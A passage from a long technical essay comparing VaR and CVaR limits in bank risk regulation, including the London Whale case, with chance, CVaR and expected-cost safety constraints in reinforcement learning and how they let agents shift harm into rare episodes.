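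This pattern doesn't prove manipulation, because a more accurate model would also have lowered the banks' requirements. In calm years they had 0.1 to 0.2 exceptions a quarter instead of the expected 0.63, so their models overstated risk. The banks' failure to fix their models after exceptions is more troubling. Sizova estimates that each extra exception in the past year reduced the chance of a model revision by 10 percentage points and the chance of a switch to a stricter model by 4 points. To isolate the effect of exceptions, the study uses differences in supervisors' legal powers combined with market volatility. This works only if powerful supervisors influence model changes in volatile markets solely through exceptions, which is doubtful because they might demand changes for other reasons.

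Sizova also examined a 2013 American rule that was meant to make banks capture market risk better. After the rule, the six American banks in the sample had about 1.5 times as many exceptions and reported about 35% less risk, compared with foreign banks. Together, these changes look like under-reporting, because a real reduction in risk, such as from trading less, wouldn't by itself produce more exceptions. But the American banks with the largest trading operations had relatively fewer exceptions after the rule, although they had the most to gain from under-reporting.

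Supervision appears to limit banks' use of lenient risk models. Mariathasan and colleagues find that low-equity and high-equity banks choose more similar models where there are more supervisors per bank. When a change needed approval, low-equity banks were no more likely than others to adopt a more lenient model, though they were 12% to 14% less likely to adopt a stricter one.

### The London Whale

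In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Journalists called the trader behind the largest positions the "London Whale". The most detailed account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. It draws on emails, recorded calls and interviews, though the main traders refused to take part.

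The portfolio belonged to the Chief Investment Office, the unit that invested the bank's excess deposits. Its net size had grown from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011. In January 2012, further purchases pushed the unit's VaR over its $95 million limit, and the whole bank's VaR over its $125 million limit, for four days. The unit was already preparing a new VaR model. The bank hurried it through approval, with limited testing and a list of unresolved problems, and began using it at the end of January.

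| | Old model | New model | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January 2012 | $132 million | $66 million | $95 million |
| April 6, 2012 | $192 million | $68 million | $95 million |

Someone had recommended cutting the limit to $70 million when the model changed, but the bank left it at $95 million. By the end of March, the traders had tripled the portfolio to $157 billion without breaching the unit's VaR limit again. Under the old model, the unit would have been over its limit continuously from mid-January.

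The new model contained calculation errors, one of which probably halved its estimate of volatility, and its designer entered data into spreadsheets by hand. The designer had never built a VaR model before and worked with the traders, and one of their managers pressed for the work to be finished quickly. The bank and the designer said the goal was greater accuracy, because they thought the old model overstated risk. The Subcommittee concluded from internal documents that the desire for lower VaR figures was a key motive. Both may be true, since the staff who wanted lower figures seem to have believed the portfolio was safer than the old model indicated.

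Outsiders couldn't see that the bank had switched models. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* (2012) reports that the bank initially published a VaR of $67 million for the unit in the first quarter, without mentioning the switch. After the losses emerged in May, it restated the figure as $129 million and returned to the old model. By then the portfolio had lost about $2 billion, and the loss reached $4.4 billion by the end of June. These losses built up over months, so they aren't directly comparable with VaR, which covers a single day.

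JPMorgan calculated what it called 95% VaR by averaging the worst 33 of the previous 264 days, according to the bank's chief examiner at its federal regulator. Strictly, that makes the metric a CVaR over the worst 12.5% of outcomes. For normally distributed losses, this average and a true 95% VaR are both about 1.65 standard deviations above the mean, which explains the label. Switching from VaR to CVaR would therefore not have prevented this failure. An error that halves estimated volatility roughly halves either metric.

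The danger did show up in other measures. The unit had limits or advisory levels on five risk measures, and its trading breached them more than 330 times between January and April. In February, another measure, which covered losses over a full year and much further into the tail, put the portfolio's possible loss at $6.3 billion. The unit's chief market risk officer dismissed the figures as "garbage", but the eventual loss was close to that amount.

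The case is mainly evidence of lenient modelling and of managers ignoring limits. The VaR limit seems to have restrained the traders while the old model was in use, and the harm grew after the bank weakened the limit. The head trader later wrote that the need to reduce VaR and capital requirements had kept the portfolio from taking a larger position in January. An official at the regulator thought that without the new model the traders would have had to cut their risk.

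One part of the story resembles displacement. In December 2011, the bank told the unit to reduce its risk-weighted assets, a measure that determines capital requirements. Banks usually do this by selling risky positions, but the traders bought offsetting ones, which made the portfolio larger and riskier. A target meant to lower risk therefore helped start the trades that led to the loss. But the traders had other reasons not to sell. One manager warned that shrinking the portfolio would leave them unable to defend its positions, and nobody can know what they would have done without the target.

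### Looking for displacement itself

None of these studies compares a bank's losses beyond an accurate cutoff with what it would have lost there without a limit. A direct test would need similar trading desks with and without a VaR limit, or desks that came under one at different times. It would also need records of their positions, because losses in the far tail are too rare to measure from results alone. Begley and colleagues' whole sample covers about 31,000 bank-days, so a loss with a daily probability of 1 in 100,000 would have only about a 27% chance of appearing in it. Records of positions could show whether desks, once a limit began to bind, sold more options that pay out in a crash, even if no crash followed.

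Basak and Shapiro's suggestion that VaR limits contributed to the losses of August 1998 is a hypothesis of this kind. Testing it would require comparing how banks and funds with and without such limits traded that month. O'Brien and Szerszen cite an earlier study by Berkowitz and O'Brien, which found that exceptions at six large American banks clustered after Russia defaulted on its debt that August. The clustering is consistent with the hypothesis, but also with models that were slow to adjust to a volatile market.

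The later crisis offers some evidence against one version of the idea, in which VaR rises at many banks at once, forces them all to sell and so makes markets more volatile. The five banks' VaRs rose together after June 2007, but the rise took months. O'Brien and Szerszen doubt that such a slow response could produce the strong effects the theory predicts.

### From VaR to CVaR

In May 2012, the Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes the Basel rules, proposed to stop using VaR for market-risk capital. The proposal came a week before JPMorgan disclosed its losses, so it was not a response to them. The Committee objected mainly that VaR does not capture the size of losses beyond the cutoff. For setting capital, the rules it completed in 2019 replace VaR at 99% with expected shortfall at 97.5%, which is CVaR over the worst 2.5% of outcomes. Banks must also calibrate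 expected shortfall to a period of severe market stress, which reduces reliance on data from calm years.

The Committee chose 97.5% for CVaR because it expected this to capture about as much risk as VaR at 99%. For normal losses the two are almost equal, with CVaR 2.34 standard deviations above the mean and VaR 2.33. The gap is wider for fatter tails. Under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of fat-tailed returns, CVaR is about 11% higher than VaR. The gap is largest for positions with rare, heavy losses. Hazard B, the 0.5% chance of losing 1,000, has a VaR of 0 and a CVaR of 200 at these levels.

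CVaR over the worst 2.5% of outcomes gives very rare losses less weight than CVaR over the worst 1%. If no outcome is a gain, a CVaR limit of 10 permits a loss of up to 25,000 at a probability of 1 in 100,000, compared with 10,000 under the 1% version.

The new rules halve the most that exceptions can add to the capital multiplier, from 1.0 to 0.5, and Sizova warns that this may encourage misreporting. But the basic multiplier also falls by half, from 3.0 to 1.5, so the maximum penalty still raises a bank's capital requirement by a third.

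Countries have moved from VaR to CVaR at different speeds. Canada and Japan began applying the new market-risk rules to large banks in 2024, while the European Commission decided in June 2025 to postpone them until January 2027. In the United States, Mariathasan and colleagues note, the Federal Reserve's 2023 proposal would end the use of banks' own models for credit and operational risk but keep them for market risk. As a result, in 2026 some large banks hold capital based on CVaR while others still use VaR.

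### Checking CVaR against results

Backtesting compares a bank's risk figures with what later happened. For VaR, a supervisor only has to count exceptions, but the test is weak. A bank with twice the intended rate of exceptions still has about a 44% chance of recording four or fewer in 250 days and avoiding a penalty.

CVaR also depends on how large the losses are. Only about six days in a trading year fall in the worst 2.5%, and one extreme loss can dominate their average. O'Brien and Szerszen estimated CVaR from the banks' past results, using a model designed for extreme losses. Before the crisis, their estimates were reasonably close to the actual average loss on exception days. During the crisis, when a measure of tail losses should be most useful, the estimates were imprecise and too low.

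There is also a mathematical objection to CVaR. To rank competing forecasts, a statistician needs a scoring rule that gives the best average score to the true value. Such rules exist for VaR, but the statistician Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011 that none exists for CVaR alone. To see why, suppose that on half of all days the cost is always 10, while on the other half it is 20 with a probability of 1.25% and otherwise 0. CVaR over the worst 2.5% is 10 for both kinds of day, so a suitable rule would have to give 10 the best average score for each. The average score over all days is the average of those two scores, so 10 would also be the best forecast for all days together, even though their CVaR is 12.5.

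Some critics concluded that CVaR could not be backtested because no scoring rule works for CVaR by itself. Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely replied in 2014 that checking one bank's model is a different task from ranking forecasts and does not require a scoring rule. A supervisor can compare the losses beyond VaR with the CVaR that the bank reported. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel later proved that suitable scoring rules do exist for VaR and CVaR as a pair. The shortage of tail data is the harder problem, and Mariathasan and colleagues note that CVaR is more sensitive than VaR to how much history a bank uses.

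The Basel rules avoid the dispute by basing capital on CVaR but still validating the models with VaR exceptions. The validation therefore ignores the size of losses beyond VaR, which the Committee changed the metric to capture. Suppose a bank's model omits a loss that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each day. The omission adds only about one exception every four years, whether the loss is twice VaR or 100 times as large, so the bank would probably pass the test even if the loss were large enough to make its reported CVaR far too low.

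## What a safety limit permits a reinforcement learning agent

The designer of a reinforcement learning agent writes down its reward, cost and limit, whereas outsiders can only estimate a trader's tastes or a bank's motives. We can therefore work out what the best policy under that limit does, even after an episode's cost has exceeded it. Under a chance constraint, the policy ignores all further cost from that point. Under a CVaR limit that affects the agent's choices, further cost still counts, but the limit allows a very rare event to be very costly.

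### Reward, cost and three kinds of limit

A Markov decision process describes a task as a series of steps. At each step the agent observes a state, such as a robot's position and battery level, and takes an action. The action earns a reward and leads to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

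A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to each action and a limit on the total. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) credits the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Let R be the total reward of an episode and Z its total cost. The agent maximizes E[R] subject to an expected-cost limit (E[Z] ≤ d), a chance constraint (P(Z > d) ≤ ε), or a CVaR limit (CVaR(Z) ≤ d). Many papers also discount later rewards and costs, but the examples below do not.

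The expected-cost limit is the standard choice, partly because it is the easiest to handle. Expected cost is a sum over states and actions of how often the policy takes each action in each state, times the cost of that action. Expected reward has the same form, so a computer can solve a small, fully known task as a linear program. A chance constraint does not have this form, because whether an episode's total cost exceeds d depends on everything that happens in the episode.

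A limit on expected cost can permit rare, enormous costs because they can have the same average as frequent, small ones. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a maze. A risk-neutral agent takes the short path to the goal, which costs less on average than the long one, but a guard occasionally appears there and raises the cost far above the limit.

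### Turning a limit into a price

Most algorithms don't enforce the limit directly. They charge the agent for cost and adjust the price until the limit holds. For an expected-cost limit, the agent maximizes the Lagrangian:

E[R] − λ(E[Z] − d)

For any fixed multiplier λ, this is an ordinary learning problem in which the reward at each step is reduced by λ times that step's cost. The algorithm raises λ while expected cost is above the limit d and lowers it while expected cost is below d, but never below zero. If the highest-reward policy already meets the limit, λ falls to zero and the limit has no effect on the agent.

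A failure penalty that a designer fixes in advance may not lead to the right policy. *Vulcan* (2018) gives an example of a task for which no fixed penalty yields the best policy under a chance constraint. To see how this can happen, suppose the constraint allows failures in at most 5% of episodes and there are three policies. The first never fails and earns nothing, the second fails in 5% of episodes and earns 4, and the third fails in 10% and earns 10. The second is the best one allowed. But with a penalty of M per failure, it beats the first only if M is below 80 and beats the third only if M is above 120, so no fixed penalty selects it.

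An agent that can randomize does even better. If it tosses a coin before each episode to choose between the safest and riskiest policies, it fails in 5% of episodes and earns 5 on average. Kushwaha and colleagues note that, in Altman's theory, the best policy in a constrained process may have to be random.

### Learning under a CVaR limit

CVaR is harder to turn into a penalty because it depends on where the worst fraction ε of episodes begins, and that point moves as the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula solves this by treating the cutoff t as another variable to optimize, with CVaR equal to the minimum over t of t + E[max(Z − t, 0)]/ε. A small increase in t raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by P(Z > t)/ε times that amount. For a continuous cost distribution, the two effects cancel when P(Z > t) = ε, so the minimum is at t = VaR. The second term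 is then the average excess over VaR in the worst fraction ε of episodes.

Chow and colleagues put this formula into the Lagrangian. Stated for an agent that maximizes reward, it becomes:

E[R] − λ( t + E[max(Z − t, 0)]/ε − d )

Their policy-gradient method repeats four steps:

1. Run many episodes with the current policy and record the reward and cost of each.
2. Raise t if more than ε of the episodes cost at least t, and lower it if fewer do.
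3. Give each episode the score R − (λ/ε) × max(Z − t, 0), and change the policy in the direction that raises the average score.
4. Estimate CVaR from the episodes and the current t, then raise λ if the estimate is above d and lower it if the estimate is below.

The method adjusts the cutoff t fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest, so t nearly settles before the policy changes much, and the policy nearly settles before λ changes much. Chow and colleagues prove that the method converges to a locally optimal policy, meaning one that no small change would improve. This policy may still be much worse than the best one overall. The proof requires a maximum episode length and at least one policy that stays strictly within the limit.

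For a chance constraint, the algorithm subtracts a flat penalty from the score of every episode that violates the limit, and it doesn't need to estimate t. Suppose each of three episodes earns 20. The CVaR method has a tail fraction of 5%, a cutoff of 4 and a λ of 0.1, so each unit of cost beyond the cutoff lowers the score by 2. The chance constraint lowers the score by 12 for any cost above 4.

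| Cost of the episode | Score under the CVaR limit | Score under the chance constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 100 | −172 | 8 |

The CVaR method discourages the last episode far more strongly than the second, while the chance-constrained method discourages both equally.

### After an episode has passed the limit

The best policy under either limit has to take account of the cost so far. Chow and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, under a CVaR limit, the policy needs to depend only on the time, the current state and the accumulated cost. Their actor-critic methods, which update the policy using a learned estimate of future cost, therefore add the remaining cost budget to the state. This also lets the agent behave differently once the budget is gone.

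Under a chance constraint with costs that are never negative, an episode whose total cost has passed d is a violation regardless of what the agent does later. If a policy meets the constraint, changing it to maximize reward alone after this point leaves the probability of a violation the same and cannot lower expected reward. There is therefore always an optimal policy that ignores cost once it has passed the limit, however much further cost this causes. If avoiding further cost reduces expected reward, every optimal policy does this.

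Under a CVaR limit, each unit of accumulated cost above the cutoff t reduces the Lagrangian by λ/ε, however high the cost climbs. Because t is at most d, this penalty usually starts before the cost reaches the limit. Under an expected-cost limit, the penalty is λ for every unit from the start of the episode.

Suppose an accident with a cost of 10 occurs in 1% of episodes, whatever the agent does. Whether or not it occurs, the agent then takes one more step. A careful step has a reward of 1 and no cost, while a reckless step has a reward of 2 and a cost of 100. The limit is 5 and the tail fraction is 5%.

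| Plan | Expected reward | Chance that cost exceeds 5 | CVaR, worst 5% | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 1.00 | 1% | 2 | 0.1 |
| Reckless only after an accident | 1.01 | 1% | 22 | 1.1 |
| Always reckless | 2.00 | 100% | 102 | 100.1 |

If the agent can't randomize, it chooses the second plan under the chance constraint. This plan earns 1% more reward than always being careful and has 11 times the expected cost, with the same probability of a violation. The CVaR limit rules the plan out. Its penalty for the reckless step is 100λ/ε, or 2,000λ, which exceeds the extra reward of 1 for any λ above 0.0005. Under the chance constraint, no value of λ makes the penalty exceed that reward.

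The difference between the two limits grows if the agent can randomize. Under the chance constraint, it could also take the reckless step in some episodes without an accident, as long as it is reckless in no more than 5% of all episodes. The CVaR limit would allow it to be reckless in at most 0.15%.

This is tolerated harm. Without a limit, the agent would take the reckless step every time, including after an accident. The chance constraint cuts expected cost from 100.1 to 1.1 but does not change what the agent does after an accident.

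Some methods give the agent just the information it needs to act this way. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, track the remaining cost budget and set it to a single failure value, −1, once it runs out. The agent can then detect that it has failed but not by how much. This suits their purpose of calculating and certifying the probability of a violation, because the size of the overrun doesn't affect that probability.

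An agent that can't observe its accumulated cost has less scope to change its behavior as that cost grows, but the ordinary state often contains the same information. A robot with a broken arm or a car with a deployed airbag has probably passed its limit, and a policy can respond to such signs without tracking cost.

A designer can also penalize costs incurred after a violation. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and penalizes every episode that exceeds the limit. The penalty covers the cost up to that point and each further cost as it occurs, so the reckless step in the example would incur a penalty of 100λ.

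### How costly a rare event may be

When costs are never negative, a CVaR limit of d on the worst fraction ε of episodes allows an event with probability p, where p < ε, to have a cost of up to εd/p. If ε is 5% and the limit is 10, an event that occurs in 1 episode in 1,000 can have a cost of up to 500. Expected-cost limits give a similar bound, since the event adds its probability times its cost to the average.

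| Limit | Largest cost at 1 in 1,000 | Largest cost at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| P(Z > 10) ≤ 5% | No maximum | No maximum |
| E[Z] ≤ 10 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| CVaR over the worst 5% ≤ 10 | 500 | 50,000 |
| E[Z] ≤ 0.5 | 500 | 50,000 |

The last row limits the expected cost to ε × d. Lu and Yi compare this condition with a chance constraint. The condition is stricter and guarantees the chance constraint by Markov's inequality, since the average must exceed 0.5 if more than 5% of episodes cost more than 10. It also guarantees the CVaR limit, because the average over the worst 5% can be at most 20 times the average over all episodes. It allows the same largest rare cost as the CVaR limit but also counts costs below the cutoff, which CVaR ignores.

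In one of Lu and Yi's tests, this extra strictness reduced reward only slightly. The agent controlled a battery in a simulated power network and earned reward for operating benefit, while overloaded transmission lines added to the cost. The best policy under a chance constraint with a tail fraction of 15% earned 4.464, while the best under the matching expected-cost condition earned 4.455, about 0.2% less. Lu and Yi present this difference as a drawback of the expected-cost condition, but a designer worried about severe overloads might gladly accept it. The difference could be much larger in tasks where small costs are common and hard to avoid.

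CVaR can also give similar scores to very different policies. For example, one policy might incur a cost of 8 in 5% of episodes, while another incurs a cost of 2 in 4.9% and 300 in 0.1%. Both incur no cost in all other episodes.

| | Steady policy | Policy with a rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.4 | 0.398 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 8 | 7.96 |
| Largest cost | 8 | 300 |

A CVaR limit of 10 allows both policies, so the agent chooses whichever earns more reward. An agent that minimized CVaR would choose the policy with the rare disaster.

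### When a limit moves harm to rarer episodes

A limit can make the worst outcomes worse than they would have been without it, but only if something links them to ordinary outcomes. A shared resource can be that link, as the single budget is for Basak and Shapiro's investor. The reckless step had no such link, because being careful in ordinary episodes used up nothing that would have prevented harm after an accident.

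Suppose a warehouse robot, like the team with two hazards, has time before each shift to check either its lifting arm or its brakes. An unchecked arm drops a load in 3% of shifts, with a safety cost of 10 and a reward loss of 2. Unchecked brakes fail in 0.2% of shifts, with a safety cost of 2,000 and a reward loss of 100. With no limit, the robot checks the brakes, because that prevents an expected reward loss of 0.2, compared with 0.06 for checking the arm. A designer then requires that the safety cost exceed 5 in at most 1% of shifts. The robot must now check the arm instead, which raises the chance of a brake failure from zero to 0.2% per shift. A CVaR limit of 10 over the worst 5% of shifts would have kept the robot checking its brakes, since CVaR is 6 with the arm unchecked and 80 with the brakes unchecked.

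The cost isn't part of the reward, so an agent with no limit ignores any harm that leaves its reward unchanged. The robot originally avoided brake failures only because they reduced its reward. Displacement is therefore less likely than it was for Basak and Shapiro's investor, who disliked every loss.

An early decision can also link ordinary and extreme outcomes. If the steady policy and the policy with a rare disaster are two routes to the same goal, an agent might take the steady route because it is faster. The chance constraint on the robot would forbid the steady route, which costs 8 in 5% of episodes, and permit the other, raising the largest possible cost from 8 to 300.

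Chow and colleagues simulated a buyer who has up to 20 periods to purchase goods while the price doubles or halves at random. Their actor-critic agent with a chance constraint had a lower VaR than the same kind of agent with no limit (2.30 instead of 3.22), but a higher CVaR (4.01 instead of 3.33). The agent hadn't found a good policy, so the higher CVaR doesn't show that the chance constraint moved harm into the tail. An actor-critic agent with a CVaR limit also met the chance constraint easily, with a VaR of 1.29, and had a lower average cost (1.34 instead of 1.82). With the policy-gradient method, the chance constraint cut CVaR from 4.46 to 2.06.

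### Reassessing risk during an episode

The limits so far apply to the whole episode, evaluated from its start. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, show how this changes an agent's attitude to risk during the episode. Their agent has no separate cost and maximizes the average of its worst 10% of outcomes. It has a 90% chance of gaining 2 and a 10% chance of landing in a bad state. In that state, it can accept 0 or take a gamble with a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 2.

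The gamble is better when judged from the start, because it raises the average of the worst 10% of outcomes from 0 to 0.7. But if the agent judges it from the bad state with the same tail fraction, the gamble is worse, because its worst 10% is a loss of 2. To keep to its original plan, the agent must change its tail fraction from 10% to 100% when it reaches the bad state, which means considering only the average outcome. An agent that follows the plan is therefore cautious at the start but becomes risk-neutral after bad enough luck.

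The constant penalty of λ/ε per unit of cost has the same effect. Once its cost passes the cutoff, an agent under a CVaR limit treats a guaranteed further cost of 10 and a 1% chance of a further cost of 1,000 as equally bad. The limit still discourages further harm at that point, but it gives no extra weight to the chance of a catastrophe.

Gagne and Dayan describe two alternatives. An agent can apply the same tail fraction again in each state, but it will abandon some of its plans, as it would in the bad state. It can also nest the calculations, taking the CVaR at each step of the CVaR at the next. This keeps its plans consistent but makes it more cautious as the number of steps grows. With a tail fraction of 10%, the nested calculation can multiply an outcome's probability by up to 10 over one step, 100 over two and 1,000 over three. In another of their examples, the nested agent accepts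 a certain loss of 4 to avoid an extremely small chance of losing 5.

A safety limit would still constrain the agent after a violation if it were applied afresh in each state to the cost still to come. After the accident, a reckless step would have a CVaR of 100 and so exceed the limit of 5, even though the accident had already broken the original limit. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) shows that limits applied throughout trading can restrain traders in a similar way. However, an agent may reach states where every action exceeds the limit, so the designer also has to specify what it should do there.

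### Learning agents and traders

A learning agent resembles a trader with limited liability because neither bears the harm it causes. The resemblance is strongest when the agent's reward leaves out that harm entirely. The agent then has no incentive to prevent the worst outcomes, like the life insurer whose owners bore no losses in a default. A limit therefore usually reduces total harm compared with no limit, although it may leave the worst episodes unchanged.

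Armstrong and Brigo's theorem that CVaR limits are ineffective does not fully carry over to reinforcement learning. Their trader sells protection against ever rarer disasters, at prices that grow without bound relative to the disasters' probability, and uses the income to offset the losses. Two common assumptions in reinforcement learning rule out this strategy.

Rewards are usually bounded. If no episode can earn more than 100, no policy can have an expected reward above 100, however large a cost it risks. Bounded rewards also limit the gain from rare recklessness, so behaving recklessly in 1 episode in 100,000 can add at most 0.001 to the expected reward.

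But a small risk can also earn reward in every episode. A delivery vehicle that drives slightly faster saves time on every trip and may cause a severe crash on 1 trip in 100,000. If nothing else has a cost, a CVaR limit of 10 with a tail fraction of 5% permits a crash cost of up to 50,000. A crash cost of 5,000 gives a CVaR of 1, so the limit doesn't bind, λ is zero and the vehicle drives as it would with no limit.

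Costs are also usually non-negative and separate from reward, so good episodes can't offset bad ones when CVaR is calculated. This protection disappears if the designer limits the CVaR of the reward itself, as *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) does to make agents more robust to disturbances. Suppose an agent earns 10 in most episodes but loses 80 in 1 of every 1,000. Its worst 1% of episodes average 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1. If its ordinary reward rises to 20, the rare loss can grow to 170 without changing that average. A limit on a separate cost would not let higher reward offset the larger loss. Ying and colleagues assume bounded rewards, so the loss can't grow without limit in their method either.

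Many papers also assume a maximum cost per step. In an episode of limited length, this caps the total cost, and the CVaR limit then determines how often the agent may reach that cap. If the total can't exceed 1,000, a CVaR limit of 10 over the worst 5% of episodes permits a total of 1,000 in at most one episode in 2,000.

### Costs that leave out severity

These results hold for the cost the designer records, which may be a poor measure of the real harm. *Recovery RL* (2020), a method for keeping robots out of danger while they learn, assigns a cost of 1 to any state that violates a constraint and 0 to every other state. Its stated reason is that such labels are easier to provide than graded costs. The method also assumes the episode ends at the first violation, so an episode's total cost is either 0 or 1.

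With such a cost, the choice between the three limits hardly matters. If an episode fails with probability p, its expected cost is p and its CVaR is p/ε, up to a maximum of 1. A CVaR limit of 0.2 over the worst 5% therefore only caps p at 1%, which a chance constraint could do directly. A robot that scratches a wall in 0.9% of episodes gets the same score as one that injures a person equally often.

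During training, ending the episode at a violation prevents reckless behavior afterwards. But a deployed robot may keep acting after a collision, in states it was never trained on. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a related approach in which any violation sends the agent to a permanent failure state with a heavy penalty. The size of the penalty affects how hard the agent tries to avoid failure, but not which kind of failure it avoids.

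Capping recorded harm has a similar effect at the top of the range. Suppose a designer records any harm above 100 as exactly 100, perhaps to keep training stable, and sets a CVaR limit of 10 over the worst 5% of episodes. If the agent causes no other recorded harm, it may cause a capped event in up to 0.5% of episodes, whether the true harm is 100 or 100 million. Without the cap, the same limit would allow a harm of 100 million at most once in 200 million episodes.

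## What trained agents do in rarely sampled parts of the tail

A limit on VaR or CVaR applies to the true distribution of costs, but a learning agent has only a sample of episodes. If the sample contains no disasters, a policy can meet the limit on the sample while violating it on the true distribution. Better statistical methods can reduce this unseen harm. To show whether a limit also pushes harm past the cutoff, an experiment must measure costs beyond the cutoff and compare them with the costs of an agent trained without the limit.

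### What a sample leaves out

Suppose a policy causes a disaster in 1 of every 1,000 episodes. A test of 100 episodes has a 90% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%. The tester needs about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster, or about 300,000 if the true rate is 1 in 100,000.

Training uses many episodes, but algorithms usually process them in batches. Greenberg and colleagues (2022) ran 400 episodes before each policy update in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. The standard method for minimizing CVaR learns only from the worst fraction ε of each batch, which here means 20 episodes when ε is 5% and 4 when it is 1%.

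Compare two policies that cost nothing except in a disaster:

| | Disaster in 1 of 1,000 episodes | Disaster in 1 of 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the disaster | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| True CVaR, worst 5% | 20 | 20 |
| Batches of 400 with no disaster | 67% | 99.6% |
| Estimated CVaR in those batches | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated CVaR in a batch with one disaster | 50 | 5,000 |
| Chance of no disaster in 250 batches | Almost zero | 37% |

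Both policies have a CVaR of 20, twice the limit of 10. With the first, a third of the batches show the violation, so the algorithm gets a noisy but usable signal. With the second, the algorithm may finish 250 updates without any sign of it.

Choosing among policies makes the error worse, because an optimizer keeps the ones that look safe. Suppose a limit allows violations in at most 2% of episodes, and 20 candidate policies each have a true rate of 5%. Each has a 12% chance of passing a test of 100 episodes. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 92%. Testing the chosen policy again on new episodes would expose most of these lucky passes, but a second test of 100 episodes would still usually miss a 1-in-1,000 event.

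### Learning only from failures

Training on the worst episodes can also stop an agent from learning at all. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and demonstrate it in a simulated maze. The agent gets 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes. When the guard is there, an agent crossing the zone loses an average of 32 more points. The short path has the higher average return, but the long path has the better CVaR over the worst 5% of episodes.

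The standard CVaR method failed to learn the long path. During training, the agent took that path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but those episodes went well, so none of them was among the worst 5%. In most updates, every episode in the worst 5% scored −32 because the agent had reached neither the guard nor the target. The method weights each of these episodes by how far its score falls below the cutoff. When all the scores equal the cutoff, every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change.

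Greenberg and colleagues prove that larger batches don't help. Suppose the worst β of a policy's outcomes all have the same score, and β is larger than the tail fraction ε. With batches of N episodes, the probability that the method escapes within n updates is at most

n × e^(−2N(β − ε)²)

For β of 25%, ε of 5%, batches of 400 and a million updates, this is about 1 in 80 million. A larger N makes escape less likely.

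Their solution has two parts. Training starts with a tail fraction of 100%, so the agent learns from all its episodes, and the fraction shrinks to its target over the first 80% of training. Meanwhile, the simulator produces difficult conditions, such as an expensive guard, more often than they naturally occur, and the algorithm corrects for the difference. The agent needed both parts to learn the long path, and with the shrinking tail fraction alone it learned the short one.

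In a second task, an agent drives behind an erratic driver who brakes hard in about 4% of episodes, and it minimizes CVaR over the worst 1%. Greenberg and colleagues also trained a risk-neutral agent to maximize average reward, a comparison that most such experiments lack. The standard CVaR agent had a worse CVaR than the risk-neutral agent. In the episode they illustrate, however, the risk-neutral agent crashes, while the CVaR agent follows too far behind, which also lowers its score. The CVaR agent's poor result therefore reflects a failure to learn a good policy and doesn't show that it caused rarer, more severe harm. The improved method improved CVaR by 28% compared with the other agents and avoided the rare crashes.

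### Assuming a bell curve

One way to estimate the tail from few episodes is to assume a shape for the cost distribution. WCSAC, a method from 2021, estimates the mean and variance of an agent's total cost and calculates CVaR as if the costs were normally distributed. Applied to the team that can guard against only one of two hazards, this gives the following figures for the worst 1%:

| | Guard against B (A remains) | Guard against A (B remains) |
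|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.4 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.96 | 70.5 |
| True VaR | 10 | 0 |
| VaR assuming a normal distribution | 4.96 | 169 |
| True CVaR | 10 | 500 |
| CVaR assuming a normal distribution | 5.6 | 193 |

The normal assumption makes both CVaR figures far too low. It also puts VaR just under 5 for the plan that leaves hazard A in place, so that plan would pass the rule that cost may exceed 5 in at most 1% of cases. Its cost actually exceeds 5 in 4% of cases. The assumption still ranks the two plans correctly here, because the variance reflects the size of hazard B's cost.

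*Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that limits a quantile of cost directly, and tests it against WCSAC. This method also assumes a shape for the cost distribution, but only in the upper tail, and learns how quickly that tail declines. A simulated robot had to reach a series of goals in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, with a cost of 1 whenever it touched an obstacle. The limit allowed the total cost to exceed 15 in at most 10% or 20% of episodes.

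Jung and colleagues trained ten agents per method in each of three environments. WCSAC met the target only in the simplest environment, although its CVaR limit should be stricter than the chance constraint. Agents with a limit on expected cost kept their average cost near 15 but exceeded 15 in about 35% of episodes. Jung and colleagues' agents stayed close to the 10% and 20% targets. In the simplest environment, they also earned more reward than WCSAC, which the paper attributes to their using all the failures they were allowed.

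Jung and colleagues checked these targets using the 100 most recent episodes, which is enough for targets this loose because a 10% target produces about ten failures in 100 episodes. The main results give average reward and the frequency of failures, but not how far the cost went above 15 when the agents failed. An agent that far exceeded the limit in its permitted failures would therefore have got the same safety result as one that barely exceeded it. The experiments also included no agent without a limit.

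### Limiting the mean and variance

An algorithm can use the mean and variance without assuming a bell curve. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

P(Z ≥ μ + t) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²) for t > 0

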